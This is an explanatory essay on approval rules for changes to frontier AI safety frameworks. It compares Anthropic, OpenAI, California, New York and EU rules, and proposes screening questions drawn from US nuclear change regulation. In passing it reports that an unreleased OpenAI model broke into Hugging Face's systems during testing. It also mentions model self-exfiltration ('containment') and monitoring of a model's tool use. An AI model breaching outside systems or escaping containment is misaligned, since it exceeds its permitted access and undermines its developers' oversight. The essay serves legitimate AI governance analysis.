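# Deciding who must approve a change to an AI safety framework

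## What is being sorted: frameworks, revisions and screening findings

A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, what safeguards those capabilities require and who decides. These developers build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025.

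AI safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them. But developers still write the frameworks and revise them, in at least one case several times a year. A single revision may both correct a typing error and remove a safeguard. This raises the question of which changes need approval before they take effect, who must approve them, and which can go ahead with only a public notice or a log entry.

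### What a framework contains

Most frameworks start from a threat model, which describes a plausible way an AI system could contribute to severe harm. The developer uses it to set a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to contribute to harm in that way. Tests, usually called evaluations, then show how close a model is to the threshold. If a model reaches it, the framework calls for stronger safeguards and names the people who judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

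Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Once a system reaches it, the company plans to maintain filters that block dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users who need an exemption, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the filters, and security controls. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report on how these measures are working. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each report.

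All twelve frameworks that METR compared include safeguards on the release of models, some form of accountability and a provision for updating the document. Nine set capability thresholds. Eight specify when the company would stop developing a model, and only seven include a commitment to testing that draws out everything a model can do.

### Why the text has to change, and how fast it does

Companies revise their frameworks partly because testing methods become outdated. Anthropic's first framework required tests every three months, but the company later changed this to six after finding that the shorter interval pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. Models also reach the existing thresholds. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, says in its framework that it will write a more advanced threshold once a model reaches the current one. Some provisions also turn out to be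 badly worded. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for the automation of AI research and conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Microsoft's framework, in the passage that METR reproduces, acknowledges that better science may add requirements or make existing ones unnecessary. Williams and Freund doubt that any current framework will remain fit for purpose, and they credit Anthropic for being willing to keep revising its own. A procedure that only made revision harder would therefore preserve a framework's mistakes as well as its safeguards.

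By Anthropic's own dates, the first four versions of its policy appeared over twenty months and the next five in about nineteen weeks. Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023, 2.0 on 15 October 2024, 2.1 on 31 March 2025 and 2.2 on 14 May 2025. Version 3.0 followed on 24 February 2026, 3.1 on 2 April, 3.2 on 29 April, 3.3 on 26 May and 3.4 on 8 July. Version 3.4 still seems to have been current on 12 November 2026, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) linked to it as the company's policy.

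This pace may not be typical. In December 2025, when Anthropic's framework was in its fourth version, METR listed OpenAI's as Version 2, and Meta was still on its first. The nine versions also don't include every change at Anthropic, because some of its goals are in a companion document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that a completed goal was removed from the roadmap on 19 October 2026.

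### Revisions and edits

A revision is a new version of a safety framework. An edit is one separable change of meaning or wording within a revision, and is the unit to screen. As a working test, two changes are separate edits if the developer could adopt one without the other, even if they share a sentence.

The developer's own list of changes is only a starting point for finding the edits. The changelog in Anthropic's policy lists five changes for version 3.4, plus typing and formatting corrections. For version 2.0 it has eleven entries, which it describes as only the most notable. One of them begins with "Clarified" but also withdraws a commitment to protect against two kinds of attack at the lower of two security levels. A reader who skimmed the headings would have seen only the harmless clarification, but the entry contains at least two edits by the test above.

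Version numbers are also a poor guide to importance, because they roughly track how much of the text the company has rewritten. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentions two changes to its thresholds and a new general commitment. The changelog also shows that the company dropped an older commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. For version 3.1, the policy page lists two minor updates that do not significantly alter the substance. In the changelog, Anthropic lists three changes and calls them "mostly clarificatory", but says that one of them, to the threshold for automated AI research, involves "some substantive changes". Both documents are public, so nothing was hidden, but a director or regulator who relied on the version number or the shorter summary would have missed these details.

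Under Anthropic's policy, that threshold helps determine when a heavily redacted risk report must go to an outside reviewer. It concerns, among other things, a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the figures in Anthropic's unredacted report of August 2026, just below the threshold of 2. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". Deleting "or expect" would have looked like tidying, but it would have removed the basis Anthropic gave for its determination.

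Large revisions pose the opposite difficulty, because a thorough rewrite is hard to follow edit by edit. As of May 2026, Anthropic offered a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. For a rewrite, someone has to list the duties in the old text and look for each of them in the new one. An overall verdict on the revision is not much help either. Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first, mainly because it dropped a commitment to pause development, and then warmed to it because it also introduced risk reports and published safety goals. That is a reasonable way to judge a document, but it does not settle who should have approved the loss of the pause commitment. A procedure that scored only the whole revision would let a gain offset a loss before anybody had examined the loss.

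### Eight questions to ask of every edit

A screening test is a fixed list of questions that someone asks about every edit before it takes effect. Each answer is called a finding and can be yes, no or unclear. The working list has eight questions, each shown here with an invented example of an edit that would get a yes.

| | Does the edit... | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | raise or narrow a danger threshold? | "Can disable a hospital's network" becomes "can disable several hospitals' networks at once". |
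| 2 | reduce a required safeguard? | One employee, where there used to be two, must authorise each copy of a model. |
| 3 | make tests rarer, later or weaker? | Tests that had to finish before staff used a model may now finish a month afterwards. |
| 4 | move decision authority or reduce independence? | The head of product takes over from the head of safety in judging test results. |
| 5 | shrink the models, risks or activities covered? | The framework no longer applies to models that only employees use. |
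| 6 | reduce what staff or outsiders see? | The company publishes a one-page summary in place of its full test results. |
| 7 | turn a duty into an aim or add an exception? | "We will suspend access" becomes "we aim to suspend access". |
| 8 | change the rules for revising the framework? | Changes to the appendices no longer follow the procedure for changes to the main text. |

The list is illustrative, and another screening test could split, merge or add questions. Most of the questions follow the parts of a framework that METR identified: thresholds, safeguards, tests, accountability and updating. Questions 5 and 7 apply across those parts, because a company can keep every threshold and safeguard but apply them to fewer models, or promise only to try to follow them.

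Six of the eight questions concern only weakening, so the answer to each of them is no for an edit that lowers a threshold or adds a safeguard. Questions 4 and 8 cover any transfer of authority and any change to the rules for revision, including changes that look like improvements, because such edits alter who will judge later ones. For example, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave a trust that helps oversee the company the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers. The answer to question 4 would be yes for that version, even though it strengthened oversight.

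The answer "unclear" is needed when the old text was ambiguous, because forcing a yes or no at this stage would hide disagreement about what the text meant. Suppose a framework requires tests "before release", and an edit changes this to "before public release". Readers who thought "release" included release to the company's own staff will think the tests now come later, while those who thought it meant public release will see no change. Both are reading in good faith, and the developer may not notice the other reading because it knows which one it intended.

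Asking eight questions about each change would produce forty findings for the five listed changes in version 3.4 and at least eighty-eight for the eleven entries for version 2.0. Most would probably be "no", and the main task is to decide what should follow from the others.

### Two failures and four paths

One way a procedure for deciding who must approve a change can fail is by letting an important edit pass unnoticed among small ones. Publishing the new text does not by itself prevent this. In the online post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside reader compared versions 1.0 and 2.0 of Anthropic's policy by hand. The reader found that the older text dealt with "containment", which covers a model copying itself out of the company's systems as well as thieves taking it, while the newer text dealt only with security. The changelog for version 2.0 does not mention this difference. Some outsiders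 now make such comparisons routinely. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a public dashboard on which the group tracks changes to developers' safety policies. This work is useful, but it usually begins after the new text is public, when the edit may already be in force.

The second failure is that every edit needs approval, so a developer with a better test has to either keep using the worse one for a while or break its own rule. Anthropic came close to this in its first year. It replaced some of the tasks it used to test whether models could act autonomously with ones it believed were better, but later acknowledged that its policy was ambiguous and could be read as requiring a formal policy update for the change. In version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance, partly because the most accurate ones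 changed too often for its board to approve each beforehand.

How much delay universal approval causes is less certain. Anthropic's board already has to approve every change to the policy, yet the company issued five versions in nineteen weeks. The greater harm may be that directors review changes less carefully. If they must approve typo corrections as well as altered thresholds, they have some reason to read both quickly, and significant changes could then get too little scrutiny. This is plausible but unproven, because the changelog does not show how closely the directors examined each edit.

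The way to avoid both failures is to send different edits down different paths. A path is the procedure an edit must follow before or after it takes effect. The arrangement proposed here has four paths.

| Path | When the edit takes effect | What the procedure requires |
|---|---|---|
| Outside approval | After two approvals | The board and a body outside the company must both agree. |
| Board approval | After one approval | The board must agree, and the company publishes the edit with reasons by the day it takes effect. |
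| Advance notice | After a fixed period | The company publishes the edit with reasons at the start of the period, and an overseer may move it to an approval path. |
| Periodic log | At once | The company lists the edit in a regular public record. |

The combination of the four paths with the eight questions is a proposal that no developer is known to use, but parts of it already exist. Anthropic currently uses board approval and a public changelog, and other industries have long sorted changes by how much scrutiny they need.

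## Check what developers and laws already require when a framework changes

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board then approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic promises to publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and to record the differences in the changelog.

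The same rule applies to correcting a typing error and deleting a safeguard. It sets no minimum wait between publishing a change and putting it into effect, and no standard that a change must meet before the directors approve it. Anthropic also doesn't explain what happens if the Trust objects. Consultation normally means that one body gives its view and another decides, and the company uses stronger words elsewhere in the policy. The Trust approves the choice of outside reviewers, and it must join the board in approving a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' AI already poses. So the Trust can block some decisions made under the policy, but this clause doesn't let it veto a change to the policy, even one that removed those powers.

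A framework's meaning can change without a change to its text. The officer who proposes amendments also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that its threshold for automated AI research would not be crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were keeping it much faster than it would otherwise have been. Because the company wrote this decision into a revision, its own rule required the board's approval. It could instead have treated the decision as an interpretation of the existing text, which would have left no edit to screen. A screening procedure should therefore count a ruling on a disputed meaning as an edit.

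The requirement to record differences between versions is also loose. The changelog for version 3.0 has only two sentences, one describing the update as a comprehensive rewrite and the other linking to a summary elsewhere. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedural commitments, which presumably include the amendment rule. The reviewer would not judge whether a change was wise.

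In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay on the February 2026 rewrite, an Anthropic insider points out that the company "has always had the ability to revise the RSP". Earlier versions warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones. The author concedes that readers could easily have thought the commitments were more binding than they were. How firm a framework's promise is depends partly on how hard it is to remove.

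### Anthropic's looser rules for its roadmap and safeguards

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is easier to change than its policy. The roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy work, which Anthropic describes as public but not hard commitments. It is "subject to change", and the policy doesn't name anyone who must approve changes to the roadmap. Staff, the board and the Trust see the full document, the public sees a redacted version, and past versions stay online. The company says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't meet that goal. Its risk reports must also discuss changes to the roadmap and any missed goals.

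A similar rule covers safeguards already in use. When a risk report describes a safeguard, Anthropic commits to either following the description or tracking "noteworthy changes and deviations" and reporting them, generally in a later risk report. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. The policy doesn't require separate approval for these changes.

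Outsiders may not learn of such a change for up to about seven months. Risk reports come out three to six months apart, and each describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. A change made just after that date may not appear until the next report, although Anthropic may disclose it sooner.

There are good reasons for some of this freedom. Filters that block dangerous requests may need changing within hours of someone finding a way round them, and a board can't vote on every adjustment. Anthropic allows the specifics of its protections against chemical and biological weapons to change, but promises to keep the measures at least as robust. That is a reasonable way to let engineers adjust the measures without weakening them. It works less well for a change such as requiring one employee instead of two to authorise each copy of a model, because the company would judge for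 itself whether the new arrangement was as robust as the old.

The looser rules can also make an edit to the policy look less important than the change behind it. The policy's table of thresholds has a column for the company's own plans, such as keeping central logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for threats. Anthropic explains in a footnote that this column only summarises commitments in other parts of the policy and in related documents. If the company dropped a goal from the roadmap, a later edit to the table would only update the summary. A director who saw only that edit could fairly call it routine, because the company would already have dropped the goal in a document that needs no board vote. The eight screening questions should therefore also cover the roadmap and lasting changes to the safeguards that risk reports describe.

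### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two frameworks with different amendment rules. The older one, the Preparedness Framework, sets out the company's own approach to severe risks. The newer one, the Frontier Governance Framework, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer framework on 28 May, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

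OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers its own updates in an appendix on decision-making. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms, reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision through the company's standard process. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's safety and security committee has "visibility" into these processes and can ask for reports, and the board may reverse a decision.

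OpenAI's directors can therefore reverse a change after it is made, while Anthropic's must approve it first. The result may often be the same if directors are alert, but an edit that nobody brings to their attention takes effect at OpenAI and not at Anthropic.

The clause sets no deadline for publishing an update and doesn't require a changelog, although OpenAI included one in the April 2025 version. The changelog lists twelve "key changes", and several would lead to a yes answer on the screening test. For example, the answer to question 5, on coverage, would be yes because OpenAI stopped handling persuasion under the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks into a category for further research. OpenAI said that its rules for model behaviour and product use would cover persuasion, and that the research category was for areas that did not meet its criteria for tracking.

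Another entry in that changelog begins with "Clarify" but adds an exception. If another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit the exception, but OpenAI can now lower a safeguard without changing the framework's text. The exception therefore needed scrutiny when it was added, and question 7 is meant to catch edits of this kind.

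OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a longer amendment rule. Seven people or groups may propose an update, including the Safety Advisory Group, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. The legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are needed to keep the framework adequate. Material updates go to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the EU. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days of the update.

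This passage is headed "Update and approval process", but OpenAI doesn't identify who approves updates. It says that material updates are "presented" to the two boards for "oversight". Presumably somebody in management signs off, and the boards may well discuss an update before it takes effect, but the wording would also let the company tell them afterwards. Updates that are not material need not go to either board, and the clause has no rule for publishing them.

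Suppose OpenAI made the change to copying models described above. Its framework gives approval by more than one person as an example of how OpenAI protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained system). If OpenAI deleted that example, the answer to question 2, on safeguards, would be yes. Whether either board heard about the deletion would depend on whether somebody considered it material. OpenAI could plausibly argue that it wasn't, since it explicitly describes its list of security measures as incomplete.

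### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, and most of its text dated from 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that two events led to the decision. The company had found that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability. During testing, another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

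OpenAI strengthened its safeguards without waiting for the new text. Constantin reported that from 7 August the company monitored Astra whenever the model used tools, with a system that needs about 20% more computing power. That monitoring would have started later if every change of practice had to wait for a revised framework. Developers should be able to strengthen safeguards at once and revise the text afterwards.

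The new framework does not seem to have come out by late November. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no such document among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September, says the company is working on a framework for the safety documentation it wants before training runs continue, but does not connect this with the rewrite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a system card, OpenAI's safety report on new models, that still uses the existing framework's High and Critical ratings. This evidence is indirect, since a new version could keep the old labels.

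In the existing text, OpenAI says that it expects to update the framework before any of its models reaches Critical capability. By November it had rated two released models Critical for cybersecurity, according to the passage that Mowshowitz quotes. If the rewrite was still pending, the models reached that level before the update. OpenAI had stated only an expectation, so it probably broke no commitment. But screening edits with the eight questions would not reveal that an expected update is missing. Review dates offer some protection, and OpenAI promises to review each of its frameworks at least once a year.

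### What California, New York and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The framework must also describe how the developer revisits and updates it, including any criteria that trigger an update. New York's amended RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, broadly follows California's approach.

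OpenAI's 30-day deadline for publishing changes matches California's. Anthropic's rule is stricter because it requires publication by the day a change takes effect. Under California's rule, a company could follow a weaker standard for almost a month before the public learned of it.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU AI Act. The July 2025 version's rules on updates cover all changes to a framework, material or not. The company must keep a changelog explaining how and why it changed the framework, with a version number and a date. Within five business days of confirming an update, it must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, access to the unredacted text. It must also reassess the framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable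 grounds to think that the framework's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, has materially declined.

OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the "publicly available summary" of the document that the Code requires. OpenAI could therefore edit the full document and send the change to the AI Office without changing anything the public can read.

A developer's obligations also depend on which document the law covers. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California's law. Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses "separate compliance frameworks" for statutory definitions such as California's. Some of the thresholds that the two companies developed for themselves are therefore in documents that the statute may not cover. If OpenAI raised the Critical threshold for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework and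 left the Frontier Governance Framework unchanged, it could argue that it had not modified the framework the law requires. A critic could reply that OpenAI describes its practices as set out in both documents together. It is unclear who would win, but a developer could avoid the argument by applying the same publication rule to both documents.

### Who decides what is material

SB 53 doesn't define a material modification. In practice the developer first decides whether a change is material, and California's attorney general, who enforces the law, could disagree later. OpenAI doesn't define a material update in its framework either, or say who decides whether an update is material. Its legal department seems most likely to decide, because it runs the process.

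OpenAI gives more guidance on its model reports, which record the risk assessment of individual models. It gives examples of events that could materially undermine the case for accepting a model's risks, including further training that changes what the model can do, new uses that increase the risk, and serious incidents. With a comparable list for changes to the framework, staff would know which edits to take to the boards.

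Without such a list, a lot depends on how a company describes its own edit. On its policy page, Anthropic calls version 2.2 "a minor revision" that amended a footnote about which attackers its security standard did not have to protect against. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision widened this to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. The company argued that the models concerned did not warrant protection against either group, partly because few employees would be capable of stealing a model. That may be right, but the edit still reduced what the standard required. Calling the edit minor did not change the procedure at Anthropic, but under a rule that covers only material changes, a company that sincerely thought the edit minor would have had no duty to tell its directors or publish its reasons.

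Anthropic has a better way of handling a vague term, but it uses it for risk reports, not framework revisions. Under its policy, a risk report is "significantly redacted" if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important in judging the overall risk. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each make that finding. Anthropic could apply the same test to revisions. An edit would then be material if a reasonable outside researcher would consider it important, and no single official could decide that it wasn't. People would still disagree about borderline cases. The screening questions leave less room for disagreement because "does this reduce a required safeguard?" is easier to answer than "is this important?"

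### Where outside approval is missing

None of these rules requires a developer to get outside approval before changing its framework. Anthropic's duty to consult the Trust comes closest. The table compares the rules.

| Rule | Trigger word | Who signs | Who is told | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | "Changes" | The board, after consulting the Trust | The public | By the effective date |
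| Anthropic, roadmap | "Subject to change" | Nobody named | Staff, board and Trust; the public sees a redacted version | No fixed deadline |
| Anthropic, safeguards described in risk reports | "Noteworthy" | Nobody named | Readers of risk reports | Generally in a later report |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "Proposed changes" | The chief executive or a delegate | A board committee has "visibility" | No deadline |
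| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "Material updates" | Nobody named | Two boards and the public | The public within 30 days; no deadline for the boards |
| California, SB 53 | "Material modification" | Left to the developer | The public | Within 30 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Any update | Left to the developer | The AI Office | Within five business days of confirmation |

The rules don't require advance notice either. Anthropic may publish a change early, but its own rule only requires publication by the day the change takes effect, and the other deadlines for publication are later. By the time outside critics respond, the company may have tested and released a model under the weaker rule, and restoring the old wording would not undo the release.

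## Draw the line between changes that need approval and changes that do not: the nuclear example

Operators of American nuclear plants regularly replace pumps, rewrite procedures and reorganise departments, and they need advance approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, for only some of these changes. Unlike the AI rules above, the regulation that governs these changes, 10 CFR 50.59, specifies which ones need approval from outside the company. It has been in force since 1962.

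The rule determines who has to review a change, not whether the change is safe. It once called a change that needed approval an "unreviewed safety question", but NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that overhauled the rule, dropped the term because people were confusing the two issues. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, likewise describes the rule as "not a determination of safety nor of overall acceptability" in *Technology Inclusive Risk Informed Change Evaluation (TIRICE)* (2024). The distinction matters for AI frameworks too. Staff can answer yes to "does this reduce a required safeguard?" without accusing a colleague of recklessness, because a yes doesn't mean the edit is bad.

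### From a proposed change to a licence amendment

An operator compares each proposed change with the latest version of the plant's final safety analysis report, including any changes the operator has made since it last sent the NRC an update. The report describes the plant and its procedures and analyses how they would perform in a range of accidents.

The operator first checks whether section 50.59 applies. NRC's *Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), a guide for the commission's inspectors, explains that some changes come under more specific rules instead, such as those for quality assurance. Maintenance is generally exempt if the plant will return to the same configuration afterwards, and so are purely editorial corrections to the report. But if an operator finds that the plant no longer matches the report and doesn't restore it, the operator must review the difference as a change.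 AI developers need a similar rule. Otherwise, a company whose tests kept finishing late could rewrite the deadline to match its practice and call the edit a correction.

The operator then screens the change. Under eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the rule as published in the government's online federal regulations, a modification counts as a "change" only if it affects what a piece of equipment is designed to do, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. Screening identifies the changes whose effect could be adverse. According to NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a later manual for inspectors, the size of the effect doesn't matter at this stage. A change goes on to a full evaluation if it has both good and bad effects, or if the operator can't confidently call its effects harmless.

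The effects may also be indirect. A safety report might describe a pump without mentioning its bearings, but an operator that replaces the bearings still has to consider whether the pump will work as described. The NRC warns inspectors that a word search of the report could miss such effects. Someone screening an AI framework could likewise search for "safeguard" and miss a new definition of "deployment" that determines when the safeguards apply.

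The last step is to evaluate the change against eight criteria.

| | Would the change... | What triggers approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | make an accident in the safety report more frequent? | More than a minimal increase |
| 2 | make equipment important to safety more likely to malfunction? | More than a minimal increase |
| 3 | make the consequences of an accident in the report worse? | More than a minimal increase |
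| 4 | make the consequences of an equipment malfunction worse? | More than a minimal increase |
| 5 | make a different type of accident possible? | A new possibility |
| 6 | make a malfunction with a different result possible? | A new possibility |
| 7 | affect a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material? | Exceeding or altering the limit |
| 8 | depart from a method of analysis that supports the plant's design or safety case? | A departure, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has approved the new method for that use |

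If a change meets any of the eight criteria, the operator must obtain a licence amendment before making it. A change to the plant's technical specifications, which are the operating limits in its licence, always requires an amendment, so the operator can skip the criteria.

Operators can't trade one criterion off against another. A change that makes an accident less harmful but increases its frequency more than minimally still needs approval. Operators also can't use one cautious change to avoid NRC review of another. They must assess the parts of a project separately unless the parts depend on each other to work. This rule is close to the test proposed above for separating edits to an AI framework.

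Some work can continue while a change awaits approval. When the NRC revised the rule in 1999, it accepted that operators could install new equipment before getting approval to use it, provided that installing and testing it didn't require approval. Operators do this at their own risk, since the NRC may refuse. An AI developer could likewise build a new evaluation and run it alongside the old one, but keep relying on the old one until it gets approval to switch.

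### How much is "more than a minimal increase"?

The NRC's 2001 guide sets the test for accident frequency as a discernible increase attributable to the change. An operator must explain its conclusion but doesn't have to prove that an increase is impossible.

For consequences, the guide gives a formula. If *D* is the radiation dose that the operator currently calculates for an accident and *L* is the regulatory limit, the new dose may be no higher than

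*D* + 0.1 × (*L* − *D*).

The operator may therefore use a tenth of the remaining margin. Suppose the current figure is 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the limit is 25. The margin is 20, so the operator can make a change that raises the figure to 7 without approval. A lower value in the NRC's review guidance may limit the increase further, while changes of around 0.1 rem don't need approval even if they exceed a tenth of the margin. The NRC allows minimal increases because it set its limits conservatively.

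Small increases can still add up, because the operator applies the formula to the current dose each time. After the change from 5 to 7 rem, the next could raise the dose to 8.8 rem. Each such change uses up 10% of the remaining margin, so if no cap applied, seven in a row would leave about 48% of the original margin without any of them needing approval. An AI developer that allowed small reductions without approval should therefore measure them from the last approved version, not the last published one.

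Criterion 8 concerns the calculation rather than the plant. Suppose a containment building has a pressure limit of 50 units, and the existing method predicts a peak of 45 in an accident. A new method that predicts 47 for the same building is conservative in the NRC's sense, because it leaves the operator less room to make other changes. A method that predicts 40 generally needs approval, because the operator appears to gain five units of margin even though the building is no stronger.

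The same comparison could work for AI evaluations, with the developer running the old and new tests on the same model. If the model came out further from the danger threshold on the new test, the change would need approval. If it came out closer or about the same distance away, the developer could switch tests more freely. This would have helped Anthropic when it replaced test tasks in its first year. It wouldn't settle every case, since two tests may measure different abilities, and a comparison on one model may not hold for the next.

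### Written reasons for a "no"

An operator that changes its plant without approval under section 50.59 must keep a written evaluation explaining why the change met none of the eight criteria. According to the 2001 guide, the evaluation can be brief, but it must be more than a checklist, and an independent reviewer should be able to follow it without consulting the person who prepared it. At least every 24 months, the operator sends the NRC a report that briefly describes each change and summarises its evaluation. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years.

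These reports leave out any change that the operator dismissed at the screening stage. Section 50.59 doesn't specifically require a record of the screening, although the NRC expects operators to keep one under their quality assurance programmes, and inspectors can check it. The NRC is therefore least likely to notice a mistaken dismissal when the operator makes it at this stage. Operators' judgements can be contentious, as the dispute over replacement steam generators at the San Onofre plant in California showed.

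This gap would matter more for AI frameworks, because the public can't inspect a developer's files. A developer should publish every edit, including those with eight "no" answers. It should also give a reason for each "no", unless the edit belongs to a category already agreed to be harmless. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy would need at most forty reasons, many of them a single sentence. "This edit changes only the name of the team" is enough if true, but "No reduction in safeguards" isn't, because it only repeats the answer.

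### Three rules for plans and programmes

Section 50.59 deals mainly with equipment, operating procedures and the analyses behind them. A safety framework is more like an operator's plans for checking work, responding to emergencies and guarding the plant. The closest model is 10 CFR 53.1565 (eCFR, *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*), which is in Part 53, the NRC's newer framework for commercial plants. Section 53.1565 has separate rules for quality assurance programmes, emergency plans and security plans. For plants under the older licensing rules, the counterparts are paragraphs (a), (q) and (p) of section 50.54.

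| | Quality assurance | Emergency plan | Security plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change that needs approval | Reduces the commitments that the NRC accepted | Reduces the ability to perform an emergency planning function | Decreases the effectiveness of safeguards |
| Form of approval | NRC acceptance, deemed given after 60 days | Licence amendment | Licence amendment |
| Analysis required for other changes | None specified | The operator must perform and keep one | None specified |
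| Report on other changes | Under a separate reporting rule, or within 90 days before operation | Within 30 days of taking effect, with a summary of the analysis | Within two months |

The quality assurance rule compares what the operator promised before and after the change, while the emergency rule compares what the plant can do. Suppose a plan calls for twelve responders, and the operator wants to use ten with better equipment instead. A test based on commitments would probably count this as a reduction. Under the emergency rule, the operator could make the change without approval if its analysis showed that ten people could do everything the twelve did and that the plan still met the NRC's standards.

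The emergency rule is more flexible, but the operator must have an analysis justifying a change before making it, and must send the NRC a summary within 30 days afterwards. People with no direct responsibility for running the programme must also review it, normally every 12 months and at least every 24. Anthropic's promise to keep certain protections at least as robust is also a test of effectiveness, but outsiders may not learn of a change until the next risk report, which could be months later. A developer that wants to be free to replace one safeguard with another of equal strength should also accept the requirements for prior analysis and prompt reporting.

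The operator needs approval to weaken its plans for physical security, guard training or cybersecurity. In its plan for responding to security threats, it needs approval only to weaken four categories of information, including the matrix that assigns responsibilities. An AI developer could draw a similar line within its own documents. For example, it could require approval to change who can halt a model's release, but not to change the list of their phone numbers.

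Under the 60-day rule for quality assurance, a change counts as accepted if the NRC hasn't replied in writing 60 days after the operator submits it. This is known as deemed approval. The operator must submit the affected pages, its reasons for the change, and its basis for concluding that the revised programme still meets the NRC's criteria and the commitments the NRC accepted earlier. The rule protects operators from a slow regulator, but a change that nobody at the NRC has read can become as valid as one it examined closely.

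Section 53.1565 doesn't extend deemed approval to changes that weaken an emergency or security plan. The text gives no reason, but losing an emergency crew could presumably cause harm sooner than weakening a system for checking paperwork. AI developers may want deemed approval because an outside reviewer could be short of staff while the company is waiting to release a model. It would be unsuitable for an edit that removed a safeguard against mass-casualty weapons, because more such edits would go through unread when the reviewer had less capacity.

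### A list of safe edits

The quality assurance rule also lists changes that don't count as reductions: corrections to spelling and punctuation, administrative improvements, clarifications and six more specific kinds of edit. Suggested equivalents for an AI framework are in the right-hand column of the table.

| Edit that the NRC doesn't count as a reduction | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Adopt a newer quality standard that the NRC has approved. | Adopt a newer version of a security standard that an agreed outside body has approved. |
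| Use an alternative or exception that the NRC has approved, if its reasons apply to this plant. | Use a test that an agreed outside evaluator has approved for the same type of model and risk. |
| Replace specific job titles with generic ones that make the function clear. | "Vice President, Safety" becomes "the executive responsible for safety". |
| Replace specific organisation charts with generic ones or with a description. | A paragraph naming the same decision-makers replaces a diagram. |
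| Delete text that repeats a guide or standard the operator has committed to follow. | Delete a sentence that repeats a duty elsewhere in the framework. |
| Reorganise, if quality staff keep enough authority and independence from cost and schedule. | Move the testing team to another department, if it stays independent of product deadlines. |

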